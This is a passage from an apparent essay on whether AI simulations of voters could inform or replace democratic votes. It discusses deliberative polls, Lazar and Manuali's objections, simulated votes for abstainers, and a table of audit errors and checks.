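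Organisers can spread the cost over many questions, though participants then have less time for each. The participants in Dallas gave their opinions on 47 proposals, so at £3,000 a person the event would have cost about £34,000 per proposal. *America in One Room* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) describes a four-day event in Philadelphia in June 2025 that covered immigration, the economy, healthcare and democracy.

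Statistical models offer a cheaper but weaker check. Researchers can estimate how opinions differ between well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise similar, then predict what everyone would think if they were well informed. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared this method with a deliberative poll of the same people. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinions on many issues. But the statistical method assumes that people who learn more would think like those who already know more.

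### A correct prediction is not a vote

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that a simulation would lack the authority of a vote even if it predicted every vote correctly, including the votes people would cast after deliberating. They set aside accuracy and ask what democracy would lose if AI agents represented voters well.

People who lose a majority vote can see how the procedure works and that it gave them the same say as everyone else, which is a reason to accept defeat. They can't inspect a language model in this way. Voters who leave politics to an agent also miss the chance to take part, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself. And an agent that extrapolates from a person's earlier answers treats their opinions as fixed, but people sometimes change their minds because they have met others who disagree.

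An audit partly answers this objection, because the losers don't have to trust the model if officials draw real voters in public and those voters' answers confirm the outcome. But an audit of 600 people includes only 0.3 percent of a register of 200,000. The other 99.7 percent have no say in the result, even with a statistical guarantee that it matches what the majority wants.

Supporters of simulation can reply that it could advise without replacing anyone's vote, for example by helping a council decide which of 50 proposals to put to a real vote. Lazar and Manuali hold a fairly similar view, since they would keep language models out of formal decisions but see a role for them in informing public debate. They also accept that equal say matters much less for the conversational rules of chatbots than for the coercive power of the state. Simulation is therefore better suited to Leike's questions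 about chatbot replies than to laws.

The other reply is that simulated votes could stand in for people who would not vote anyway. Majumdar and colleagues propose this as a remedy for low turnout, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* makes a similar case for investors whose fund managers now vote for them. The alternative to a simulated vote is then no vote, or a vote by a fund manager who may know little about what the investor wants.

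This reply is weaker than it seems because simulated votes can reverse the result among people who voted. Suppose 120,000 of the 200,000 voters take part and reject the proposal by 63,000 to 57,000. If a model casts votes for the 80,000 abstainers and gives the proposal 55 percent of them, it passes by 101,000 to 99,000. Some abstainers may also have chosen not to vote. The organisers could reduce both problems by simulating votes only for people who have agreed to this and can cancel their simulated vote.

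The abstainers are also hard to audit. The proposal needs more than 53.75 percent of their votes to overturn the result, so an audit would have to distinguish 55 percent support from 53.75 percent. That takes about 9,500 answers on average, and people who didn't vote may not be willing to answer a survey either.

### Errors and the checks that reveal them

| Error | What an audit of the winner does | Extra check |
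|---|---|---|
| Wrong winner, clear margin | Almost always leaves the outcome unconfirmed | A second bet on the opposite outcome |
| Wrong winner, very close vote | Usually leaves the outcome unconfirmed, as it would with the right winner | A real vote |
| Right winner, wrong share | Confirms the winner and misses the error | An estimate of the share from the same answers |
| Group errors that cancel | Confirms the winner and misses the errors | Separate estimates, with about 200 people per group for a 10-point error |
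| Different choice with more information or after deliberation | Tests present opinion instead | A random group that studies and debates the question before voting |
| Different choice in the future | Tests present opinion instead | A time-stamped prediction and a new sample later |
| Wrong prediction for people nobody can ask | Can't test it | None; a worst-case calculation shows whether they could change the winner |
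| Bias from nonresponse | May confirm a wrong winner unless refusals count as votes against | Visits to a random sample of nonrespondents |
| Answers completed by AI | May confirm a wrong winner | Interviews by telephone or on paper |
| Wrong outcomes on unaudited questions, or after a model update | Doesn't cover them | A new random sample of questions |
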